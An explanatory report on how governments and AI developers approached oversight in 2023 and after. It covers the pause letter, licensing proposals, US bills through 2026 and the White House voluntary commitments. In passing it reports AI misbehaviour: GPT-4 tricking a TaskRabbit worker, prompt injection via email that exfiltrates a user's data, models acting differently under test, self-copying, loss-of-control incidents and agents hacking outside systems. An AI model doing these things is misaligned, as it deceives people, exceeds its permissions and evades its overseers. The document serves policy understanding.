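# Government and developer cooperation on AI oversight and enforcement in 2023

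## What governments and developers were asked to do in early 2023

In 2023, governments and the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems began to work out who should oversee those systems, how, and with what power to punish companies that break the rules. Most of this work took place in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom. By the end of the year, it had produced company pledges at the White House, a US executive order, a British institute for testing models, a declaration by 28 countries and a provisional deal on an EU law. Many of the ideas behind these measures had already appeared by April in an open letter and a policy brief from one campaigning nonprofit.

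OpenAI, an American developer, released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. By early February 2023 ChatGPT had more than 100 million users, and Google soon announced a rival, Bard. On 14 March OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model that accepts images as well as text. It also published a technical report on the model's abilities and a "system card", which sets out a model's risks and what the developer has done about them. OpenAI withheld the details of how it built the model, which Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, called a departure from the norm for such documents. OpenAI therefore controlled what officials and other outsiders could learn about a very widely used product.

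### Terms

Developers train a model like GPT-4 by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until its output fits a vast body of text. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. In early 2023, Meta, the owner of Facebook, offered its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but Akhil reported that the weights were circulating on the file-sharing network BitTorrent within days. Some developers publish their weights on purpose, and these models are called open-weight models.

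Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Many proposals use it to decide which models a rule should cover, because it tracks a model's abilities fairly well and a developer can state it before anyone has tested the model. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is at least as capable as the best models so far and might have dangerous abilities. People can use a general-purpose model for many tasks, and drafts from 2023 often call it a "foundation model".

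Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or do harm in order to find its weaknesses. In an example from GPT-4's system card, testers could prompt the model into tricking a freelancer on the hiring site TaskRabbit into solving a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. An external audit is more formal, in that an outside body checks a developer's model or controls against a stated standard, and the developer can fail.

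A rule is binding when a regulator or a court can penalise whoever breaks it. Frameworks, guidelines and public promises are non-binding, and a company that ignores one risks its reputation and perhaps some customers.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "superintelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, pointed out that the order left legal definitions unchanged for now. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reported that some agencies still used the old term in December.

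### The open letter and the policy brief

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Existing products and other AI research could continue. During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter quoted OpenAI's statement that independent review before training might become important "at some point", and said that point had arrived.

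Most of the press coverage dwelt on the pause. Another paragraph matters more for what governments did later. In it the institute asked developers to work with policymakers, during the pause, to speed up the building of "governance systems", which should include at least:

- new regulatory authorities dedicated to AI
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
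- provenance and watermarking systems, to tell real content from synthetic and to trace leaked models
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public funding for technical safety research
- institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption that AI will cause

The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Prize for his work in AI; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; Elon Musk; and Emad Mostaque, head of the developer Stability AI. Three research scientists at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also signed, but the Future of Life Institute's list of prominent signatories includes no chief executive of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic. The exact number of signatures is uncertain. Akhil put it above 30,000 on 31 March, while the institute counted 27,565 on 5 May and admitted that pranksters had added false names before it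 tightened its checks.

Two months later, the heads of OpenAI and DeepMind, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, did sign a statement, along with more than 350 others (Goudarzi, 2023). Its single sentence called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but did not call for anyone to stop anything.

The details came on 12 April. The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) is a brief for governments, and its advice was to hold whether or not the labs paused. It makes seven recommendations:

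1. Require outside audits. General-purpose models, models trained with large amounts of compute and systems likely to affect people's rights or wellbeing would need a certificate from an accredited auditor before release. The developer would have to show that it had reduced the risks and disclose those that remained.
2. Regulate access to computing power. A developer would complete a risk assessment before it could use large amounts of specialised compute. Governments would monitor data centres, chip firmware would alert regulators to unauthorised training runs, and cloud providers would check who their customers are.
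3. Set up national AI agencies. On a blueprint by the economist Anton Korinek, an agency would decide which systems fall under its oversight, order impact assessments, act on the risks they reveal and publish the lessons.
4. Establish liability. Developers of general-purpose systems, and of systems for critical functions, would be strictly liable, meaning that a victim would not have to prove negligence. Companies that deploy a system with the developer's permission could share the liability.
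5. Prevent and track leaks. Developers would have to watermark their models, by hiding information in the weights or training the model to respond to secret triggers, so that they could identify a stolen copy.
6. Fund safety research. The institute cited an estimate of about 100 full-time researchers worldwide on making AI safe, against nearly $100 billion of private investment in AI in 2022. It wanted at least a quarter of the resources of any national AI laboratory to go to safety.
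7. Set standards for AI-generated content and recommendations. People should be able to tell whether content is synthetic and whether they are talking to a chatbot, and a system that gives advice should put the user's interests first.

The brief splits the letter's item on provenance into two, one on leaks and one on content, and drops the call for institutions to cope with disruption. It also demands much more than the letter, since nearly all of its recommendations need legislation. The institute conceded that six months might not be enough to carry them out, but argued that a pause "would hold the moving target still" while lawmakers started.

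### The law each government started from

The EU was furthest along. The European Commission had proposed an AI Act in 2021, and the European Parliament and the member states were still negotiating it. As the Future of Life Institute described the draft, a "high-risk" system would have to pass a conformity assessment, a check against set standards, before deployment and again after any substantial change. An independent body would have to carry out the check for some systems. The proposal predated ChatGPT, and its treatment of general-purpose models was in dispute. Akhil pointed to a report by the Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks lobbying, on large technology firms' efforts to keep such models out of the Act.

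The United States had no general AI statute, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, published a risk management framework on 26 January 2023 at the direction of Congress. NIST had worked on it for 18 months and received about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organisations. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) describes a trustworthy system as safe, secure, explainable and fair, among other things, and divides an organisation's work into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities and applies across the other three. For a particular system, "map" means working out its context and risks, "measure" means assessing those risks, and "manage" means deciding what to do about them.

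The NIST framework is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute fairly objected that an organisation could follow it and still "accept" risks that fall on other people. The OECD's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an entry in a database of national policies, still lists it as non-binding. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the framework, and the revision was still in progress in August 2026.

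Britain had a government Office for Artificial Intelligence but no AI statute, and a white paper of 29 March 2023 proposed leaving AI to existing regulators. So only the EU had a draft law that lawmakers could quickly amend to add duties for developers. In the United States and Britain, any fast action had to be voluntary or rely on powers that officials already held.

### Objections and replies

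Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers whose work the letter cited in a footnote, a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models known as "Stochastic Parrots". On 31 March, three days after the letter became public, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that it ignored existing harms: the exploitation of workers, the taking of data on a massive scale, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws that make companies disclose their training data and model designs and take responsibility for their products' output. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, made a related case in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, noting that a pause on new models does nothing about the ones already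 in use. One of their everyday examples was the news site CNET, which had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial articles and later found errors in 41 of them.

The Future of Life Institute answered in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that present and future harms both need work and do not exclude each other. Bengio conceded more to the critics in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, writing that harm to people alive today is more tangible than distant risk and that every risk should be weighed by its size and probability. Kapoor and Narayanan were plainly right about the pause itself, but their criticism applies less well to the letter's list of governance systems, because liability, audits and provenance rules would all reach existing products. Gebru and colleagues said they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including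 provenance. The two camps disagreed more about which dangers to put first than about what the law should require.

Others thought a pause was unworkable. Margaret Mitchell, who also co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. Meyer (2023), in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*, reported that Arati Prabhakar, the White House science adviser, had heard much talk of pulling the plug but was "not sure there is a single plug". Fortune (2023) quoted the computer scientist Andrew Ng telling his Twitter followers that only governments could enforce a moratorium, and that it would be "awful innovation policy" for them to halt a technology they did not understand. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause*, the transcript of a public conversation between the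 two, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that governments should regulate products that reach the public, as they do drugs and aircraft, but leave research alone.

The Future of Life Institute had a usable answer to Mitchell's question, which was to pause only training runs above a set threshold of compute. Very few companies could train at that scale. Kapoor and Narayanan doubted that such containment could last, since a compressed model built on LLaMA, in the same class as the older GPT-3, already ran on a 2020 laptop. But running an old model on a laptop does not show that anyone can train a new frontier model cheaply, and the pause concerned only frontier training. Ng's point about enforcement is a weaker objection than it sounds, because the letter itself called for a government moratorium if the labs would not act. His real disagreement was about whether there was any reason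 to pause. He spoke of AI that matches people across the board as perhaps 50 years away, and six months hardly matters on that timescale. Bengio had been surprised by the speed of progress and would probably not have signed such a letter a year earlier. Progress since then has been much closer to what worried Bengio than to Ng's timetable.

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, opposed the pause "because it will simply benefit China", according to Prakash (2023), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause*. He also feared a "race to the bottom" among companies, but he expected governments to respond clumsily and preferred that industry first agree on its own guardrails. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google's parent company, also declined to pause and said he supported regulation instead. The Future of Life Institute replied that six months is too short for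 anyone to catch up, and that nobody wins by building a system they cannot control. Its point about six months is hard to reconcile with the policy brief. If the governance work needed longer than six months, the pause might too, and a longer pause would give rivals more time to catch up.

### Six and twelve months later

No major developer paused. In September, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) cited a stronger EU draft, hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and polls in which Americans favoured a slowdown. But Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, said in the same document, "No new laws have passed." The institute now also wanted developers to register large accumulations of compute and get a licence before deploying the most powerful systems.

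*The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, March 2024) gives the institute's assessment after a year. It reports that companies had, if anything, sped up. Governments had also acted, through the American executive order, the British summit and the European Parliament's vote for the AI Act, but the most powerful systems remained "largely ungoverned". Anthony Aguirre directs the institute and was judging his own campaign, so his admission that the pause failed is more credible than his claim that the letter sparked a global debate. The letter surely drew attention, but the EU bill and the American framework were both under way before it, and the institute offers no evidence that any government acted because of the letter.

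| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 January | NIST publishes its AI Risk Management Framework |
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March | Date of the open letter calling for a pause (public from 28 March) |
| 29 March | The British government publishes its AI white paper |
| 31 March | Italy's data protection authority announces a temporary block on ChatGPT |
| 12 April | The Future of Life Institute publishes *Policymaking in the Pause* |
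| 16 May | Sam Altman testifies before a US Senate subcommittee |
| 30 May | AI executives and researchers sign the one-sentence statement on extinction risk |
| 14 June | The European Parliament adopts its negotiating position on the AI Act |
| 21 July | Seven companies make voluntary commitments at the White House |
| 26 July | Four developers announce the Frontier Model Forum |
| 30 October | President Biden signs an executive order on AI |
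| 30 October | The G7 countries publish a code of conduct for AI developers |
| 1–2 November | Britain hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park |
| 2 November | Britain launches its AI Safety Institute |
| 8 December | EU negotiators reach a provisional deal on the AI Act |

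## Proposals for licensing and a dedicated AI regulator

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee that a new agency should license any AI effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and be able to revoke the licence. The Future of Life Institute added licences to its demands in September. Under licensing, nobody may carry out an activity until a regulator has given permission, as is already the case for airlines, drug makers and banks. Unlike a fine, which comes after a company has done something wrong, licensing lets the regulator stop the company beforehand, provided the regulator can recognise the danger.

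Altman also asked for safety standards built on dangerous-capability evaluations, such as testing whether a model can copy itself and escape, and for independent experts to check the results. He said compute would be the easiest way to decide which models need a licence, though a test of abilities would be more accurate, and that smaller companies and open-source projects should be exempt. Gary Marcus, testifying at the same hearing, also wanted an agency, along with a safety review before wide release similar to the one for new drugs. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and preferred rules for particular uses of AI.

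### The argument of "Frontier AI Regulation"

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published in July, made the fullest case for licensing. Its 24 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, along with academics and Anton Korinek, whose blueprint for a national agency the Future of Life Institute had borrowed. The paper addressed the risk that frontier models would have dangerous abilities, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or evading human control. The contributors did not think any model then in use had such abilities, but they wanted the rules to cover the next generation because nobody could tell in advance which model would be the first to have them.

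"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" based its case on three problems. The first, the "unexpected capabilities problem", is that particular skills can appear suddenly, even though a model's average error falls smoothly as developers add compute and data. The paper gives modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi as examples, but acknowledges that other researchers dispute the pattern. More skills turn up after release, when users train the model further, connect it to a search engine or ask it to reason step by step. No test can cover every task that a general-purpose model might do well.

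The "deployment safety problem" is that users can get around a model's refusals even after its developer has trained it to refuse harmful requests. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email that make an AI assistant reading the inbox send the owner's data to a stranger. Many harmful uses are indistinguishable from good ones within the model, since writing propaganda takes the same skill as writing an advertisement.

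The "proliferation problem" is that the most advanced models of 2023 cost tens of millions of dollars to train but very little to run. Once a model's weights are released openly or stolen, far more people can misuse it than could have built it. Others can also copy a model quickly. In March 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 trying to recreate ChatGPT from Meta's LLaMA, although later work suggests that this method does not match ChatGPT's capabilities.

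Together, the three problems are reasons not to leave AI to the regulators of hospitals, banks and power grids. The people most likely to misuse a dangerous model are criminals and hostile states, which no sector regulator supervises. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted oversight to begin during development, and proposed three building blocks. Experts, companies and consumer representatives would write safety standards. Regulators would be able to see what developers are doing through disclosure duties, audits and protection for whistleblowers. Mechanisms to make companies comply would range from voluntary certification, through an authority with powers to investigate and fine, to licences.

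The paper's support for licensing is more cautious than Altman's. It reserves licences for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches look inadequate, and warns that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. The contributors disagreed about how to define a frontier model. They proposed four initial standards that could apply sooner: assess the risks thoroughly, bring in outside experts, base decisions about a model's release on the assessed risk, and continue monitoring it afterwards.

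### One model through a licensing regime

The paper leaves most of the procedure open, but its options can be combined into a single process. For example, the developer of a hypothetical model called Kestrel plans to train it with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The law in this example covers every general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold that Anderljung and colleagues offered as one possibility.

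The developer first registers the training run. The regulator needs to know the planned compute, data and method, and must keep this information secure because rivals and foreign spies would want it. Compute is a practical test at this stage, and anyone who can pay for that much compute can probably pay for compliance too.

But a fixed threshold goes out of date. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, then after two years a model as dangerous as one that first took 10²⁶ FLOP to train will take only 2.5 × 10²⁵, and the law will not cover it. Anderljung and colleagues suggested lowering the threshold by a formula as methods improve. Developers can also cross the threshold in stages. If one company publishes the weights of a model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and another group trains it for 3 × 10²⁵ more, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, yet neither training run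 exceeded the threshold. As a possible remedy, the paper suggests minimal requirements for open releases at a lower threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁴ FLOP, which would bring many more developers under the regulator.

Kestrel's developer next needs a licence to develop the model. To get it, the developer shows that it can protect the weights from theft, keeps a register of safety incidents and assesses the risks before training begins. It may train small versions first to predict what the full model will do. Governments already control some other research this early. Experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and accept inspections. The regulator has to judge both the security and the forecast. The forecast is less reliable, because the small versions will lack any skill that appears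 only at full size.

Training takes months, and the developer tests saved copies of Kestrel along the way. Its staff may well be using the model before the public hears of it. The paper gave this early testing and use as one reason to license development as well as release. Another was the risk that someone steals or leaks a model before release. The argument for licensing development has held up well. On 16 September 2026, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Future of Life Institute complained in a letter to Senate leaders that companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. A licence required only at release would have come too late to cover those incidents.

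Before release, the developer and outside experts test what dangerous things Kestrel can do and how reliably it does what people intend. The regulator must know how much more harm a person could do with the model than without it, since instructions that anyone can find in a library add little danger. The outside testers need skill, time and nearly the same access as a customer. Even then, they may miss a dangerous ability because they did not know how to bring it out, or because models can behave differently in tests than in use. A shallow audit could be worse than none if it leads the regulator to believe that Kestrel is safe.

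Suppose the tests find that Kestrel can help design vaccines but can also predict which variants of a virus would escape them. The paper's four-level scheme would class it as having severe risks but some safe uses. The developer may release it with strong safeguards, such as identity checks on customers, limits on further training and a ban on some applications. If the tests found no severe risk, Kestrel would need no extra restrictions. If the results were inconclusive, the developer could release it under close watch for perhaps 12 months and keep the weights away from risky recipients. If Kestrel could design a pandemic virus and order its manufacture by itself, the developer would have to contain it securely and consider deleting it. Deciding which level applies takes judgement, and the developer will have a large financial interest in the decision.

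After release, the developer repeats a light version of the assessment about every three months and before any large update. It also reports incidents and is prepared to withdraw the model at short notice. Withdrawal works only while Kestrel runs on servers belonging to the developer or its partners, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

### The versions put to Congress

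On 8 September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a one-page framework for an American AI law. It proposed an independent oversight body that would license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To keep a licence, a company would have to manage its risks, test models before deployment, control its data and report incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules. People harmed by AI could sue, and companies could not use Section 230, the law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post, as a defence.

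The framework went further than Anderljung and colleagues had. It covered models already on the market, for which they had thought licensing might be excessive, and facial recognition, which has little to do with frontier models. Licensing was popular at the time. Anderljung and colleagues cited an April survey with 70 percent support for having a regulator approve certain AI systems in advance, and Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, had also called for licensing.

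Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a smaller first step in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (July 2023). Developers would tell a government office about their large models, including how they had built them and what the models could do. Much of the information could stay confidential. A registry is far easier for the government to run than a licensing system, because officials can record a model without deciding whether it is safe. A later licensing body could also use the registry to identify the developers it needed to license.

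### Capture, open models and expertise

A company that already has lawyers, security staff and a testing team can absorb the cost of a licence more easily than a newcomer. The regulator would also need advice from people who understand frontier models, and most of them work for the companies it would regulate. Economists call it regulatory capture when an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. At the May hearing, Senator John Kennedy asked whether Altman was qualified to run the proposed agency. Altman replied that he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people.

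Anderljung and colleagues named regulatory capture and the concentration of power among the dangers of their proposal. Their remedies include waiting periods before officials can join a company they regulated, staff rotation, independent experts, and subsidies for smaller developers. These are sensible, but none removes the fixed cost of compliance. Several contributors to the paper also worked for companies likely to hold the first licences.

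OpenAI's later actions fit poorly with the simplest version of the charge against it, that it wanted licences to shut out rivals. In August 2024 it opposed a California bill much milder than licensing, arguing that rules for frontier models belonged at federal level. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". A company that wanted licences to keep out competitors would probably not have dropped them so soon. The record fits better with a company that supported regulation in principle but was less keen on specific rules, which is also a reason not to let companies write those rules.

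Kestrel's licence requires identity checks, limits on further training and the ability to withdraw the model, none of which a developer can promise after publishing a model's weights. Licensing could therefore amount to a ban on openly releasing any model above the threshold that poses a serious risk. Anderljung and colleagues accepted that open models lower costs and let academics examine what companies build. They argued for holding back only the most capable models until release is shown to be safe, much as security researchers keep a software flaw secret until the maker has fixed it. The comparison is imperfect because software flaws are usually fixed within months, while nobody knows how long a dangerous model would have to be held back. Most open-source projects, however, use far less than 10²⁶ FLOP for training, so a high threshold would exempt them.

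Neel Guha and colleagues developed the point about expertise in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), which examines disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They argue that proposals often do not match the harm that prompted them, and that goals such as safety, privacy and accuracy can conflict once written into a rule. All four approaches are also difficult in practice because government has to enforce them, control their scope and find measurements on which experts agree. The last requirement is especially demanding for licensing because Kestrel's regulator needs a pass mark, which a registry does not, and researchers have not settled what it should be.

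Some of the people behind the 2023 proposal accepted much of this in *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024). The paper assumes that regulators have limited expertise and that safety practices are still immature. It recommends that the law begin with broad principles, such as a duty to develop frontier systems safely, while regulators watch closely how companies comply and urgently hire people who understand the technology. Precise rules would follow. This is a good answer to Guha's group on standards, since an official may be able to tell that a company's safety plan is poor without being able to write a better one. But it makes the capture problem worse, because a regulator that decides by broad principle has more discretion, and companies have more to gain by influencing it.

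Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), offers a different reply. He studies "approval regulation", in which a company may sell a product only after it has run required experiments and a regulator has accepted the results. Drug regulators start out knowing no more about a new medicine than its maker does, but because they control access to the market, the maker has a strong reason to produce the evidence. In 2010, Carpenter, Justin Grimmer and Eric Lomazoff argued that approval can even help a market grow, because buyers have more confidence in products that pass. Carpenter's earlier article *Protection without Capture* (2004) uses a mathematical model to show that a regulator can end up favouring early entrants even if no company controls it. An apparent bias towards incumbents therefore does not prove corruption, though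 it still disadvantages newcomers.

*An FDA for AI?* (2024), by Carpenter and Carson Ezell, argues that the drug model does not transfer easily to AI. A regulator must first define the product. A drug is a fixed molecule taken in a known dose, whereas an AI model like Kestrel changes with every update and every tool a customer connects to it. Many different parties shape how it behaves, and nobody can reliably estimate the probability of the worst harms. The paper suggests learning from lighter forms of regulation and improving the tests first. The objection about expertise is the strongest of the three objections, and it mostly concerns when to start licensing. A government that cannot yet judge a frontier model has good reason to build a registry and a testing staff before it issues licences.

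### What became of licensing in the United States

California came closest to a binding law on frontier safety in 2024. Senate Bill 1047, from State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, be able to shut the model down, hire outside auditors and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Developers would have decided for themselves whether to release a model, and the state attorney general could have sued them over that decision, so the bill was not a licensing law. An earlier version would have created a state division for frontier models, but legislators removed that provision in August.

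Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on size and cost, when a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous, and that it took no account of where a system was used. The first objection is a fair criticism of compute thresholds in general. The second does not address the 2023 argument that the worst misuse would happen outside any supervised setting. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law based mainly on disclosure.

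Congress has passed no licensing law, and most of its recent bills propose weaker measures. In December 2024 a bipartisan group of senators proposed an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to test frontier models for extreme risks before deployment, as MacKenzie reported in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*. In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the programme would be mandatory for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a company that refused to comply would pay at least $1 million a day. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested the same 10²⁶ threshold two years earlier.

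Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act in July 2026. Senator Warner's office (2026) described it as a mandatory testing environment for the most advanced models before deployment. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), by the law firm King & Spalding, describes a weaker requirement. A developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) a model's weights and supporting software at least 21 days before release and enter the model in a public registry, but it could release the model before the NSA finished and ignore the agency's advice. Withholding access could cost the developer at least $100,000 a day. The bill selects models by what they can do, as Altman had preferred in 2023, and leaves the tests to a new board at NIST. It would require more of developers than the executive order of June 2026, which keeps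 testing voluntary and rules out licensing.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, put forward the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) the same month. The bill would create a public registry of frontier developers and make them disclose who owns them, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. This is a partial version of the registry of models that Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly had wanted. ARI objected that the bill leaves developers to decide whether to release a model that poses a serious threat. The bill would also override state laws immediately, while the private auditors it relies on would take years to establish.

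Other lawmakers wanted the government to have the power to block AI models. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a July bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. By September, senators were negotiating over a duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A licence requires approval before release, while a blocking power allows release unless the regulator intervenes. An understaffed agency would therefore delay releases under licensing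 but miss dangers under a blocking power.

The negotiations came at an unusually favourable time. AI agents had hacked into outside systems that summer, and current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly warned that their own products might threaten human existence. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal demanded a vote on their bill and wrote that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough". But House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before the November elections, and President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

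The Senate talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). The same day, Warner sought unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, for a separate safety bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected. Warner promised to keep trying, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026).

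Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went well beyond licensing that month with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, as Reason reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026). It has not become law. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

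## Voluntary commitments by developers

Companies can make voluntary commitments without waiting for Congress to act, as a licensing law would require. In May 2023 the White House called the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to a meeting about the risks of their products. By 21 July those four companies, Amazon, Meta and the chatbot start-up Inflection had made eight voluntary commitments, which carry no legal penalty of their own. American officials turned to voluntary commitments again in September 2026. By then, researchers had checked how well the companies kept their 2023 commitments.

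### The eight commitments of July 2023

The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, takes up three pages. The companies promised to:

1. Red-team their major new models, using outside experts as well as their own staff. The tests would cover biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, the control of physical equipment, a model's ability to copy itself, and social harms such as bias.
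2. Share information with each other and with governments about dangerous abilities and attempts to get around safeguards, through a forum that they would set up or join.
3. Guard unreleased model weights like their most valuable trade secrets. Only staff who needed the weights would have access, and each company would run a programme to detect threats from insiders.
4. Reward outsiders who report weaknesses, through bounties, contests or prizes.
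5. Develop watermarks or similar methods so that people can recognise AI-generated audio and images, along with tools to check whether an item came from the company's own system.
6. Publish a report on each significant new model, covering its safety tests, its limitations, the uses it is and is not fit for, and its effects on society.
7. Give priority to research on societal risks, including discrimination and threats to privacy.
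8. Build frontier systems that help with problems such as cancer and climate change, and support education about AI.

These promises vary widely in how much they require of the companies. An outsider can easily check whether a company offers a bounty, but would struggle to judge whether it has given enough priority to research on bias. The eighth commitment mostly describes what the companies already hoped to do.

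*Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, by Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examined what the voluntary commitments left out. The companies promised to test their models, but the paper pointed out that the commitments did not explain how the results would affect the decision to release one. They also did not say how a company should decide whether to publish a model's weights, a question on which Meta disagreed with most of the other companies. The watermarking promise did not cover text, so it would do little against written disinformation. The omission about release decisions matters most, because a company could have found that its model helped novices make a weapon, released it anyway, and arguably broken none of the eight commitments.

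The White House called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. When more companies signed in September, the White House described the commitments as a "bridge to government action" and announced that an executive order was coming.

### Which models and which companies

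In July the White House limited five of the eight commitments to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". These five covered red-teaming, model weights, bounties, watermarks and public reports. The White House gave GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. These commitments therefore applied to none of the models that people were already using. Read literally, they also excluded any new model slightly weaker than GPT-4.

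*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the clause changed two months later, in September, to cover models more powerful than the most advanced one the signing company had produced. This was an improvement because few of the new signatories had anything close to GPT-4, so most of them would have promised very little under the July wording. The new wording still left out each company's existing models and any smaller model it released later.

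The companies signed in three rounds:

| Date | Companies |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| July 2024 | Apple |

All 16 companies made essentially the same promises, although their businesses differ widely. Nvidia mainly sells chips, Adobe sells design software, and Scale AI prepares training data for other developers.

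### The Frontier Model Forum and company safety policies

The promise to share information produced the quickest result. On 26 July 2023, less than a week after making their commitments, four of the companies (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) set up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safe development of frontier models. Its aims included standardised, independent evaluations and a common set of good practices. Competitors who exchange information risk breaking antitrust law, and Ee and O'Brien thought the White House's endorsement might ease that worry. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Inflection, the other July 2023 signatory, had not joined by the end of 2024.

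The forum has published technical reports on managing risk, but outsiders cannot see what its members tell each other. Companies were slower to share information with government. By the end of 2024, Wang and colleagues could find only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, that had arranged to share non-public information with the US government. Both had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models for testing.

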